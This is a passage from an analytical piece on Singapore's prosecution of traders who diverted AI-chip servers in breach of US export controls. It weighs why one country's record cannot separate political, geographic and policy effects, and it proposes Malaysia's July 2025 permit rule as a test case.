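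Singapore's policy on foreign controls helps explain what officials could do after the servers arrived more than why they came. American law applied to the sales regardless of Singapore's policy, so the traders still had a reason to lie to their suppliers, but Singapore's prosecutors had to build their case on fraud. Such a policy is not unique to hybrid regimes. Malaysia had no specific permit rule for American AI chips until July 2025.

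### What one country cannot prove

Singapore has had the same ruling party, a busy port and much the same policy on foreign export controls since restrictions on AI chips began. Because none of these has changed while the others stayed the same, the country's record is not enough to separate their effects. Nor is it enough to show how much chip diversion police have missed, since a country may have many prosecutions because diversion is a serious problem or because its investigators are better.

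Singapore is also unusual among hybrid regimes because it is rich, has little corruption and depends on foreign companies' trust. Its leaders therefore have strong reasons to protect its reputation. A poorer state with similar elections might behave differently.

Comparing hubs over time would help show how much export policy matters. Malaysia's permit rule is the nearest thing to an experiment, because it changed the law while the country's political system and location stayed the same. If diversion through Malaysia fell and traffic through neighbouring countries without such a rule rose, export policy would look more important than it does now. Researchers would need permit records and server serial numbers from before and after July 2025 to check this, and neither appears to be public.
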